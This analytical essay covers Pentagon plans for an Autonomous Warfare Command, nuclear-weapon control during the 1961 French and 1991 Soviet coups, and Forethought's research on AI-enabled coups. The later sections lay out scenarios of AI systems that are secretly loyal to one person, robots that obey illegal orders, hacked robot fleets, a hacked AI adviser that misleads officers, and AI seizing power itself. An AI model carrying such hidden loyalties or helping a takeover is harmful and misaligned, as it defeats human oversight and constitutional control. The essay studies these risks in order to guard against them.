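A team called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command. Owen West, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. The team is to test what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which troops, engineers and companies modify robots together in quick rounds. Money and decisions are supposed to move closer to combatant commands and frontline units. Military Times reports that the team will also test robots in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

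Testing in combat could conflict with Directive 3000.09. The directive exempts tests and exercises from its definition of fielding, but it counts operational use as fielding even if the weapon is a prototype. An autonomous drone sent to attack real enemies as an experiment should therefore already have its second approval or a waiver. Rapid modifications may also conflict with the directive, because a substantial change requires a new review. If Agincourt works as fast as Hegseth hopes, officials will be tempted to loosen the review or waive it routinely.

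The command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027, but sources disagree about whether it needs a new law. Vincent (2026) writes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The second account is more convincing because it names the provision and a recent precedent. The command's special powers over budgets and purchases may still need legislation, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander.

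In a one-page memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser set deadlines of the end of December for discussing the command's powers with Congress and 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee for commander. If Congress passes no legislation, they wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The word "available" limits Hegseth to passing on powers that the law already gives him, so he cannot give the command a budget that Congress has refused. He can still do a lot with those powers. In the summer he had already put the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and a task force against enemy drones under the single office that reports to Feinberg. Most of the command might exist before Congress has voted on it.

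The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command similar to the one Hegseth wants, with its own budget line but less power over buying. It was unclear in the autumn whether the final bill would include the command.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. The Pentagon asked for $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but put the request in a separate spending bill that was unlikely to pass. Hegseth said the group would help launch the command. In the Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, John Ferrari, a retired general, said the money had to arrive by Christmas or not at all, because a new Congress sits in January. A Pentagon spokesperson replied in the article that an earlier law already funded the expansion of uncrewed systems. Ferrari also doubted that anyone on Hegseth's panel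 of officials knew how to build such a command. Hegseth plans to appoint a commander and let that officer work out how to build it.

### Musk, Luckey and Project Meridian

In the same speech Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich lead it. Luckey is a founder of Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, and Gingrich is a former Republican speaker of the House of Representatives. Michael is in charge of commissioning the study. According to MeriTalk, the group will map how war is likely to change, identify what American forces lack and propose solutions. Its report is due on 28 January 2027.

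Musk and Luckey would have influence through the project's advice, but no authority over any robot. Both have a business interest in that advice. If they conclude that the army lacks drone swarms or satellite links, Anduril and SpaceX will be among the obvious companies to supply them. The Pentagon has good reason to consult people who build such things, but it could have reduced the conflict of interest by choosing project leaders who do not sell to it. Two weeks after the announcement, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connections, and Musk and the government disagreed about who had decided to slow them. The project could usefully begin by examining that dispute.

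### Buying robots or directing them

The new commander's power would depend mainly on whether the command only buys robots or also directs them in combat. A buyer could order all 200,000 attack drones the Pentagon wants by 2027 without having the right to launch any of them. If the command also directed the drones, one officer would control a large armed force and would need far fewer people to carry out his orders than a general with the same firepower in tanks.

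Most of the evidence suggests that the planned command's role will be to buy robots. The Korea Times describes a command for "building and providing" them, and Hegseth said in October that it would become the department's main purchaser of autonomous technology. The services appear to be keeping robots in their own units. The National Law Review describes Army plans to build them into its aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineer formations, where the officers who command the troops would presumably also control the robots.

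Other signs suggest that the new command will run operations. Combatant commands normally do, and Hegseth spoke of fusing operations with procurement. West and Strasiser wrote that the approved mission includes delivering "persistent combat power". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command under the new headquarters. These components could manage training and purchases, or they could relay combat orders. The announcements don't settle this, so the law or order that creates the command will have to.

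Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, objects to both versions. He thinks a combatant command is an awkward structure for buying, and would prefer something like the Missile Defense Agency, where a three-star officer develops technology and then hands it to the services. He objects more strongly to a command that would take over drone operations from all the services, which he calls "a very bad idea". He argues that drone crews have to work closely with the troops around them, and that a distant headquarters would get in the way.

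Cancian is concerned with winning battles, but keeping robots under many local commanders also makes it harder for one general to misuse them. If he is right, the United States would not have to choose between military effectiveness and that protection. The protection is weaker against a president, who can lawfully give orders to all 11 combatant commanders. But a president would still need several of them to go along with an illegal order, whereas he could replace a single robot commander with someone more willing.

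A buying command could also gain more control over robots than the law gives it. It would probably choose the software for many kinds of robot. If it also ran the servers that send out updates and issued the keys that make robots accept commands, its staff could disable or alter machines across the whole military without the authority to order any into battle. Congress could prevent this by leaving the keys with the units that use the robots and letting each service test updates before installing them. A rule to stop any one person from directing enough robots for a coup would have to cover the people who hold the keys as well as the officers who give the orders.

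## Nuclear weapons in the coups of 1961 and 1991

Governments have for decades kept nuclear weapons behind codes that only a few officials hold. In 1978 the analyst Lewis Dunn argued that in countries prone to coups, access to these weapons "could become a sought-after source of power and bargaining leverage". The French nuclear historian Bruno Tertrais revives the argument in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013). If Dunn was right, plotters might seek control of an army's robots for the same reason. Two attempted coups in nuclear states, France in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1991, allow a test of his claim.

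### The generals' revolt in Algiers

In April 1961 France had about 480,000 troops in Algeria, most of them conscripts, fighting to keep the territory French. President Charles de Gaulle had just begun to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April, Generals Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud, Raoul Salan and André Zeller launched a revolt to stop him. By morning they held Algiers and could count on about 25,000 men.

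About 1,000 miles to the south, near the town of Reggan, engineers were preparing France's fourth nuclear test. They had planned it for 24 April or later, then postponed it to 1 May because the device was not ready. Within a day or so of the revolt, Paris ordered them to carry out the test on or after 24 April. Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who ran the tests, and asked him to wait. Yves Rocard, one of the scientists who led the programme, remembered Challe's words as "keep it for us, it will always be useful".

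Thiry knew Challe from the air force and gave him a vague answer. For about a day he may not have known which side to support. His test team answered to Paris, but the general commanding French forces in the Sahara had joined the rebels and was telling every unit there, including the base, to obey Challe. Some troops at Reggan openly sympathised with the revolt. The base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. The engineers urged Thiry to fire the device soon because the heat was ruining their instruments and they feared that the rebels would use the device to bargain with Paris.

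Thiry set the test for dawn on 25 April. According to one engineer, a colleague drove the core of the device to the test tower in a small Citroën while the guarded convoy travelled empty. The device exploded at 6:05 with a yield of at most 1.2 kilotons, though the engineers had expected between 6 and 18. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew that.

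### Why did de Gaulle bring the test forward?

The American strategist Donald Brennan wrote in 1968 that the French had set off the device to keep it out of the rebels' hands. According to Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), his two-page article relied largely on one unnamed participant, and people embellished the story as they retold it. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, spoke to former French officials and concluded in 2008 that the story was untrue. He later seems to have become less certain, since RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) presents the reason for the test's timing as an open question.

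Tertrais used memoirs, interviews and a leaked official report, and he thinks both versions are too simple. Paris did hurry the test, but mainly because de Gaulle wanted to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge. Three men who had worked with him said so in interviews in the 1990s. The timing of the test supports their account. If de Gaulle had been afraid of losing the device, he could have had it destroyed at any hour, but the team waited for dawn, when it could take the best optical measurements. The army also went ahead with a planned exercise in which close to 200 soldiers waited in trenches near the blast or drove tanks towards its centre, as Jadaliyya (2022) describes.

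Thiry probably also went ahead because he was worried about the security of the base. Sandstorms threatened to spoil the measurements, and Tertrais attributes his decision to test anyway partly to this worry. The evidence is mostly the memories of elderly men, and some of it conflicts. Pierre Messmer, the defence minister at the time, said in 1992 that he knew of no pressure from the rebels to stop the test, which does not fit Rocard's account of the telephone call.

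The generals made little effort to get the bomb. Tertrais found no sign that they had timed their revolt around the test, and two of them had opposed the nuclear programme. To take Reggan by force, they would have had to fly a regiment into the desert when they needed all their reliable troops to hold the coastal cities. Even then, they could not have used the device as a weapon, because the machinery for assembling it was built into the test tower. It made more sense to win first and take over the base along with the rest of the army. The revolt failed because few other units in Algeria joined it, and it had even less support in France. Tertrais leaves open whether news that the rebels had the bomb would have helped them.

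### Gorbachev's briefcase

The Soviet plotters of 1991 were much closer to their country's nuclear weapons. Vladimir Kryuchkov, chairman of the KGB (the Soviet security service), and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, led a group of officials opposed to a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics more power. President Mikhail Gorbachev was due to sign it on 20 August. Two days earlier, they put him under house arrest at his holiday home in Foros, Crimea, according to the National Security Archive (2011).

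The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a nuclear briefcase, code-named Cheget. Each briefcase was a portable terminal linked to a secret communications network. Its main purpose was to let the president authorise a nuclear strike, which officers at command posts would then carry out. A team of officers followed the president everywhere with his briefcase.

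Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the evidence that prosecutors collected from this team. At 4:32 pm on 18 August, the officers on duty, in a guesthouse a hundred metres from Gorbachev's, lost every link except a radio telephone to the local exchange, and the exchange soon stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer that this was how it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that the president knew. In Moscow, the team's commander heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The next day his superiors ordered the team home, and the officers flew to Moscow with the terminal, its memory erased.

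In the 1991 coup, the KGB was able to cut off Gorbachev, the Soviet commander-in-chief, without codes or a fight because it ran his telephone lines and decided who could enter the grounds where he was staying. He regained control of his nuclear briefcase about 73 hours after losing it.

Yazov and Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the general staff, both supported the coup and had their own briefcases. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported soon afterwards that the plotters had held the release codes for 76 hours. But historians disagree about what they could have done with them. The team's commander told prosecutors that nobody could use the system without the president's terminal. Citing two specialists in nuclear command, Tsypkin writes that operators in Moscow then deactivated the other two briefcases. He also cites reports that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed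 to block any orders from the plotters.

Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, believes, on the contrary, that the two remaining briefcases gained their full powers once the president was out of contact. He points out that Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert for several hours on 19 August. Missile submarines of the Northern Fleet prepared to fire from their piers. At an air base near Khabarovsk, in the far east, crews loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers for the first time that one navigator could remember.

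If the unnamed navigator is right, the plotters could raise the alert regardless of what the service chiefs had agreed. This does not show that they could have launched nuclear weapons, since the order to raise the alert might have gone out through ordinary channels. Both historians accept that the general staff could have retaliated if another country had attacked, but it is still unclear whether it could have struck first. The American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control that September and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021).

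Even on Sokov's account, the briefcases did little to help the plotters. He suggests that the alert was meant to warn the United States and its allies not to interfere. But the plotters' real opponent was Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, who was in the Russian parliament building in the middle of Moscow, and they could not use a nuclear missile to arrest him. Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom they put in Gorbachev's place, probably never received a briefcase. Tsypkin thinks that senior officers were in no hurry to give one to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and might soon be out of power. The officers had to accept Yanaev as president before he could have a briefcase, so it could not help him become president.

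The evidence for Dunn's argument is stronger outside the two coups. In January 1990, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize Soviet nuclear weapons near Baku, and a bomber crew fired a cannon to clear a crowd from the runway so that it could fly some of the weapons out. As the Soviet Union broke up, Ukrainian officers studied whether their new country could take over the missiles on its soil. They found that it could in principle, but that the long-range missiles could not hit anything nearer than the Urals and so were useless for deterring Moscow. Some Ukrainian leaders were still tempted to take them. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who reviews these cases in Sokolski and Tertrais, calls control of the weapons "a totem of power". People wanted them for status and as something to bargain with, even when they could hardly have fired them.

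### The attack on parliament that never came

Yazov sent troops into Moscow early on 19 August, as Meduza (2021) recounts. Thousands of people gathered around the parliament to protect Yeltsin, and a few tank crews went over to his side. The plotters prepared an assault for the second night by paratroopers, Interior Ministry troops and Alpha, the KGB's special force, but it never took place. Alpha's officers later said they had refused to attack because they would have had to kill large numbers of civilians, and army commanders said they had stalled. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles some distance from the building. Yazov withdrew his troops the next day.

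These accounts may be unreliable, because the men who gave them had a strong reason to say that they had opposed the losing side. Kryuchkov and other plotters denied ever giving a final order to attack. Some of the evidence does date from the coup itself, though. Sokov notes that Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, openly refused to follow the plotters' orders at the time.

The refusals are probably the main reason the coup collapsed within three days and with so few deaths. The plotters had no other way to remove Yeltsin, and trained troops could almost certainly have taken the building. Taking it might not have won them the country, though, since protests had broken out in many other cities. They had also missed an easier chance on the first morning, when a handful of men could have arrested Yeltsin at his country house. Some officers may have refused because the plotters already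 seemed likely to lose, and might have obeyed a more confident leader than Yanaev.

The officers who looked after Gorbachev's briefcase, by contrast, obeyed. When they asked what was going on, a KGB general told their senior officer that it was none of his business and that he should keep working. Their superiors in Moscow arranged the flight home. Tsypkin blames an old fear of the KGB, but the order they received was also easier to obey, because they only had to pack up a terminal, whereas Alpha's men knew they would have to shoot people.

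### Coded locks and the always/never problem

Since the early 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon unusable until a higher authority releases the code. A thief, or a crew that wanted to fire without orders, could not arm the bomb. The locks came after Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found in 1960 that, according to Tertrais, the protection for American nuclear weapons in Europe amounted to one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

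Feaver describes the difficulty with all such measures as a conflict between "always" and "never". A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it, and must never work otherwise. So that weapons can still fire after a surprise attack, commanders spread them out, move them around and allow junior officers to act if headquarters is destroyed. But weapons are easier to protect from theft and misuse if commanders keep them in a few fixed places and withhold the codes. Each extra lock is also another way for a weapon to fail in war, because the code may arrive late or not at all.

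In practice, military planners tend to favour "always". Until 1977, America's Strategic Air Command reportedly had procedures for launching its long-range missiles that bypassed the normal codes. In the early 1980s, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks. Until 1998, Britain kept a bomb that crews armed by turning a bicycle lock key. China has leaned the other way, and in peacetime a separate organisation keeps its warheads apart from the units that would launch them.

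The Soviet briefcases were a compromise between the two aims. One man was supposed to authorise a strike, but the country also had to be able to retaliate if he was dead, so two other men had briefcases too. Sokov argues that this arrangement made the system vulnerable. Plotters could use a procedure meant for replacing a dead president to replace a living one, if they confined him to his holiday home and cut off his telephone. By Sokov's count, only three people had to collude: the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Gorbachev and then Yeltsin took control of the leaders' bodyguards and telephones away from the KGB, but as far as is publicly known, neither changed the briefcase system.

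A coded lock would not have helped Gorbachev, because it stops only people who lack the code. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, says no safeguard is reliable against misbehaviour "at the very apex of government".

### How far robots resemble nuclear weapons

An army of robots would share the weakness that the KGB exploited at Foros. Its designers would have to decide whom the robots obey if the commander-in-chief stops answering. If they obey nobody, an enemy can paralyse the army by killing one person or jamming one link. If they obey a deputy, a disloyal deputy has a reason to silence his superior. The outcome would depend heavily on who runs the communications, as it did in 1991.

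Control of armed robots would be far more useful to coup plotters than control of nuclear weapons, so the comparison fails on this point. Nuclear weapons are few, seldom move and are almost useless for holding a city. Challe could not have policed Algiers with the device at Reggan, but armed robots could patrol streets, guard a television station or clear a crowd. Yazov had plenty of tanks in Moscow but too few people willing to use them on civilians. Robots could have made up for that shortage if the technicians had gone along.

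Robots are also much harder to capture, because there are so many of them. The French device was in one place, under one general. Nobody could seize tens of thousands of drones by taking a single base, since hundreds of units would still have their own. Plotters would have to control something that all the machines share, such as the update servers, the keys or a satellite network like Starshield. They would gain little from trying to seize an army's robots without such a shared system, so any system of this kind needs the protection that governments give to nuclear codes.

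The conflict between "always" and "never" is harder to settle for robots because they are used so often. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while staying locked for its whole life, but a drone has to be unlocked to help soldiers under fire. If each of Ukraine's robot supply runs needed a code from the capital, many would start late or not at all. Any coded lock for robots would therefore have to open far more often than a nuclear one, and for far more people.

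People also become used to orders they receive every day. Thiry hesitated for a day over a single nuclear test, partly because he could see that his choice would help one side or the other. An operator sending out his hundredth patrol of the month has much less reason to ask who is giving the orders.

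## The argument that automated forces make coups easier

The Soviet coup of 1991 failed mainly because too few armed men would act against a crowd. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that future plotters could avoid this problem by using robots. Forethought researches how advanced AI could change society. Its report covers both military coups, in which officers overthrow a government, and self-coups, in which a leader in office removes the checks on his power.

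The argument is that every ruler needs many people to cooperate, but AI and robots could do those people's work and obey whoever controlled them. Armies would rush to adopt the machines for fear of falling behind their rivals, before anyone had properly settled whom the machines should obey. One person or a small group could then seize or keep control of a country without winning many people over.

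Davidson and his colleagues are writing about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to do everything a soldier does. They wrote in April 2025 that all the dangers they describe would require AI much more advanced than any that existed then. They added that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

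### Why rulers need willing soldiers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this is why the Chinese Communist Party lacks absolute control. Many people in the army would disobey if the party did something truly terrible, and the party has to keep the workforce fairly content.

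*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. If it mistreats them, or does too much harm to the people they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse a particular order, individually or as an organisation. Automation weakens both restraints, because a machine that simply follows orders has no grievances and no relatives among the people it is used against. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. A government might automate its police only to save money or to keep up with its neighbours, and discover years later that nobody in the force could refuse its orders.

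One of these restraints is the threat of a coup. Officers who can remove a tyrant can also remove an elected president, and they have often done so. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and Davidson puts the number of attempts at about 400. Robots that obeyed only the head of state would help protect him from a group of colonels, but they would also make it easier for him to overthrow the constitution. Automation would therefore shift the opportunity for a coup from officers who command troops to the people who give orders at the top, write the software or hold the keys, rather than make every coup easier. Some citizens might welcome this in a country where colonels seize power every few years.

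Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that democracies avoid coups largely because each side expects to do better by keeping to the rules. A party that loses an election expects decent treatment and another chance to win. Democracies also keep their generals out of politics. These habits are backed by soldiers who would not go along with a coup, and AI could replace many of those soldiers. The machines would then have to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must. Shulman adds that they would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, because a plotter could otherwise install software that obeys illegal orders.

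Deciding which orders are illegal may be the hardest part. Shulman notes that in several Latin American crises, the president opposed the congress, the supreme court was sometimes divided, and the army ended up choosing a side. A robot trained to obey the law would have to choose too. Human officers have no better legal answer, but they can argue with each other, wait a day or change their minds.

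### Replacing soldiers in a hurry

In 2026 robots mostly worked alongside soldiers. Ukraine's ground robots mainly carried supplies, and people had to load, charge and repair them. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that existing AI systems in general made soldiers somewhat more effective but did not provide automated tanks and planes that maintained themselves.

A plotter with today's robots would still need their crews to cooperate, since any technician could leave a battery uncharged. This is a real obstacle, but a smaller one than needing the cooperation of an infantry battalion. Fewer people would have to cooperate, and each would have an easier task to accept, because charging a robot is much more like packing up Gorbachev's nuclear terminal than like storming the Russian parliament.

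Davidson thinks a coup could happen before robots had replaced every soldier, because plotters have rarely needed a whole army. The cost of replacing soldiers may also fall quickly. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced. That estimate is for general work. Fighting would wear robots out faster, and the enemy would destroy many of them.

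Forethought expects competition between countries to overcome armies' natural caution. If AI speeds up weapons research, a country that holds back could soon face an enemy with far better machines, and a minister could easily dismiss the danger of a coup as speculation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson accepted that the danger is obvious enough for people to raise the alarm, but he doubted that they would win the argument, because a future coup is hypothetical while a foreign army is already visible.

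Shulman describes the same pressure in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. A country with a lead of a year or two can decide not to build a robot army that might overthrow its own society. Once its rivals have nearly caught up, its leaders may take the risk. Shulman was talking about AI systems seizing power for themselves, with a largely automated army ignoring its government's orders, but the pressure to build such an army would be the same if the danger came from a human plotter.

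By Shulman's reasoning, a large lead is safer because it leaves time for testing. Forethought worries about a large lead because one company or government could then have far better AI than anyone able to check on it. Both arguments can be right, and together they suggest that neither a close race nor a large lead offers much protection.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports the claim that competition leads to rushed deployment. The Pentagon's rules let officials skip the review of an autonomous weapon when the need was urgent, but Ukraine still prohibited fully autonomous operation, even though it had more reason to hurry than almost any other country.

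### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could give a few people control over an army's machines, and illustrates each with invented scenarios.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution. In the military scenario, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power grows. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. So in some circumstances the robots will obey an illegal order, including one that helps him stage a coup.

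This is the most believable of the routes because nobody has to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots. Armies already expect a weapon to do what its operator wants, and hold the operator responsible for breaking the law. That rule makes sense for a tank, but it becomes dangerous if it still applies after software has taken over the operator's work, because there is then no operator who might refuse an order. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson says that current American law might allow robots that simply obey the president. Trump's June 2026 memorandum did not settle the question.

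Commanders also have a reasonable case for wanting robots that obey. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, imagined officers asking whether a robot should stop during a war to consider constitutional law. Pentagon officials made much the same complaint about Claude. A leader planning a coup could make this argument too, and his colleagues would struggle to tell that he had another motive.

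Secret loyalty is an AI's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create it. He would replace his engineers with AI that obeys him, then tell it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until one designs the software for military robots. In its scenario, a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves does this as head of an American government project launched in 2030. The army's drones, tanks and communications all end up loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House, and the generals cannot call them off.

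For the story to happen, AI has to replace most of the engineers who might notice, the army has to depend heavily on one developer, and its tests have to fail. Forethought concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, although researchers had built simple models that hid their aims until they had a chance to act on them. Reeves could test the secret loyalty in simulations, but he could not rehearse the coup with the army's real robots, so he would have to trust that the loyalty had survived several generations of redesign.

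If he succeeded, though, the usual checks on a commander would fail, because inspectors could read every order and find nothing wrong until the robots acted.

The remaining route is exclusive access to advanced AI. A plotter with much better AI than everyone else can hack into the robots without having to command them or write their software. In Forethought's scenario, a government centralizes AI development, and the president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking tools for themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks his own army's robots, disabling some and using the rest to impose martial law. He then disbands the legislature.

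A president who already commands the army would still need to hack its robots if they had a good rule against illegal orders, or if the officers who directed them refused to obey him. Exclusive access is therefore dangerous even to an army that has dealt with singular loyalty. Hacking would work best if the robots shared a software flaw, which Forethought considers likely if one developer's AI has designed most of them in a rush.

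Exclusive access could also help someone build a private army. Forethought imagines a chief executive whose automated factories make general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up his company, he orders the robots to make tiny armed drones, which he uses against important officials and officers. This route doesn't depend on the state having robots. But factories need land, electricity and raw materials, so hiding what they are for would be easier than hiding the factories themselves. Davidson accounts for this by suggesting that such a company might grow quite openly and switch to weapons within a few months.

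### Convincing the other officers

Forethought's scenarios are mostly about gaining control of machines, while research on real coups gives at least as much weight to what officers believe about each other. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid killing their fellow soldiers and to be on the winning side, so they support whichever side they expect the others to support.

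Before a coup, officers' expectations of one another protect even an unpopular government. An officer who hates the government still expects his colleagues to arrest him if he rebels, and they will, because each of them expects the same. Plotters have to make officers expect the coup to succeed instead. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. They occupy important buildings to make the claim believable, and avoid obvious exaggeration. When nobody objects, listeners take the silence as further proof.

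Some plotters do this in a single meeting. They gather the senior commanders and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. A few of the commanders may be sympathetic and others undecided, but if none of them objects, each has good reason to think the rest have joined.

Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of an army might be enough to carry out a coup if it stormed the right buildings and kept the main commanders quiet. Most of the other soldiers might prefer the old government but not know that their colleagues did too. If they knew, the coup would fail. The French generals who attempted a coup in 1961 began with roughly one in twenty of the troops in Algeria, but failed to convince the rest that it would succeed. This view would also explain de Gaulle's hurried nuclear test as a signal to officers who had not yet chosen a side.

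A plotter who controls robots does not have to persuade them that he is winning, and they will not desert if he starts to lose. But robots are weaker evidence than soldiers that he has support. When a battalion takes a radio station, other officers learn that its commander and several hundred soldiers have sided with the plotter. Robots outside the same station show only that someone has the control codes, which he may have stolen. Officers who still command troops could reasonably conclude that he has few supporters. While an army still has both soldiers and robots, the robots may be less useful for starting a coup than their firepower suggests.

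In Forethought's scenario for a more conventional coup, the plotters get round this without armed robots. Officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it so that it tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. The message is meant to change what officers expect one another to do, which, if Singh is right, decides the outcome. The plan might fail if officers telephoned one another, so the plotters would also want to disrupt the telephones, as the KGB did at Gorbachev's holiday home.

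If the army, navy and air force each had robots, two of them could stop a coup by the third, but only if they decided to act in time. Davidson says 10 per cent of the machines could be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Engineers might well design robots to do nothing when orders conflict because that seems safe, but in a coup it would help whoever moved first. Rival services would give much better protection if each held its own keys and had people with clear authority to defend the government.

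### Fifty units and one program

Suppose a plotter gives an illegal order to 50 units of soldiers, and each unit has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. Now suppose the order goes to 50 units of robots governed by one software policy, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the policy will refuse it. All the robots will behave alike, so the chance that all 50 units obey is 95 per cent.

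The difference matters only if the plotter needs nearly every unit. In the human army he should expect two or three units to refuse. If he can manage with 45 units, his chance of getting them is about 96 per cent, slightly better than with the robots. Shared software helps him far more when refusal is likely. If each human unit were as likely to refuse as to obey, his chance of getting at least 45 would be about two in a billion, but it would be one in two if a single program with the same odds controlled all the robots. An order to fire on a crowd in the capital is closer to this case than to the one where few units refuse.

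Singh's work makes clear that real soldiers do not decide independently. One public refusal can lead to others, and so can one public show of obedience, so a human army behaves a little more like a single program than the 8 per cent figure implies. A plotter could not safely ask 50 colonels whether they would support a coup, but he may be able to reduce his uncertainty about the robots in advance. Forethought suggests that a leader could ask his own AI advisers whether the army's systems were loyal enough to support one.

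Shared software can protect a government in the same way. If each of 50 human units had a 95 per cent chance of refusing to join a coup, there would be about a 92 per cent chance that at least one joined, and a plotter may need only a few. If one refusal rule governed the whole robot force and was 95 per cent certain to work, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that any robots joined. The government's engineers could also test the rule beforehand on thousands of invented orders, which isn't possible with human units.

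Davidson accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that robots could end up more resistant to coups than people, because human soldiers might support a coup if they thought the government was corrupt and failing, while engineers can design robots that wouldn't. This works only if the rule against coups covers the right cases and nobody can secretly replace it. If the rule made one machine wrongly refuse an order, it would also make the others refuse, so it could paralyse an army during a real invasion, much as a lock on a nuclear weapon can fail when the weapon is needed.

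### Could 10,000 drones do it?

Wiblin asked Davidson in January 2025 how many robots a coup would take. Davidson answered that plotters would have to seize symbolic targets, arrest the politicians in power and keep other forces from acting, but would not have to defeat the existing army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for that. If AI also helped the plotters build alliances and seem stronger than they were, he said, they might need "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones".

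He offered no calculation, and the number was plainly a guess. The episode's summary, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, made it sound firmer with the line "History suggests maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power," and left out the condition about political strategy. There is historical precedent for the few battalions but not for the drones, because no known coup has relied on them.

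A battalion usually has between several hundred and a thousand soldiers, so three might have about 2,000, and 10,000 drones would be about five for each soldier. These drones could not do all of the soldiers' work, which includes arresting ministers, searching buildings, guarding doors and checking who comes in. A one-way attack drone can kill a minister or frighten him into hiding, but it cannot arrest him, and it works only once. Patrol drones would last longer. If each could fly for half an hour and then had to charge for an hour, about 3,300 of the 10,000 would be in the air at any time. They could watch many streets if the weather held, nobody jammed them and many people kept changing the batteries.

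The figure of 10,000 drones also looks oddly small next to existing fleets. The Pentagon wanted at least twenty times as many attack drones by 2027, and Ukraine had already built far more than that in a single year. If 10,000 drones were enough by themselves, many generals could already have used them to take power. They can't because hundreds of separate units hold the drones, and somebody in each unit would have to agree to launch them. The important word in the claim is therefore "obedient", because the danger depends more on how many people must consent to a launch than on how many drones there are.

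The number of drones a coup would need also depends on the target. A few hundred might decide the outcome in a small capital with an unpopular government and officers who already expected a coup. But 100,000 could fail against an army whose officers trusted each other to resist, especially if the drones faced good defences.

People resisting a coup could also use cheap drones to threaten a plotter's headquarters or his parked robots. Ukraine has shown how much a weaker army can do with such weapons. Drones would make a hostile city harder to hold, but they would do less to restore the old government, because resisters would still have to organise while the plotters watched the streets and perhaps controlled the phone networks. Violence could even push undecided officers towards the side that promised order. Cheap drones also make it easier for a small group to start a coup, so it is hard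 to say which side they favour overall.

### Keeping power after the coup

Seizing a capital may take only a day, but governing the country afterwards requires far more cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic government. He expects that if the army were automated but other work still depended on people, a coup in the United States would bring the country to a halt, because people would refuse to work for rulers they thought illegitimate.

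He sees two ways AI could rescue the plotters. First, robots that followed instructions would fire on protesters. Human soldiers are very reluctant to do this to people from their own country, and a ruler who is unsure of them may not dare to give the order. Second, AI could replace strikers, though this would require automating the economy as well as the army, which is a much larger undertaking.

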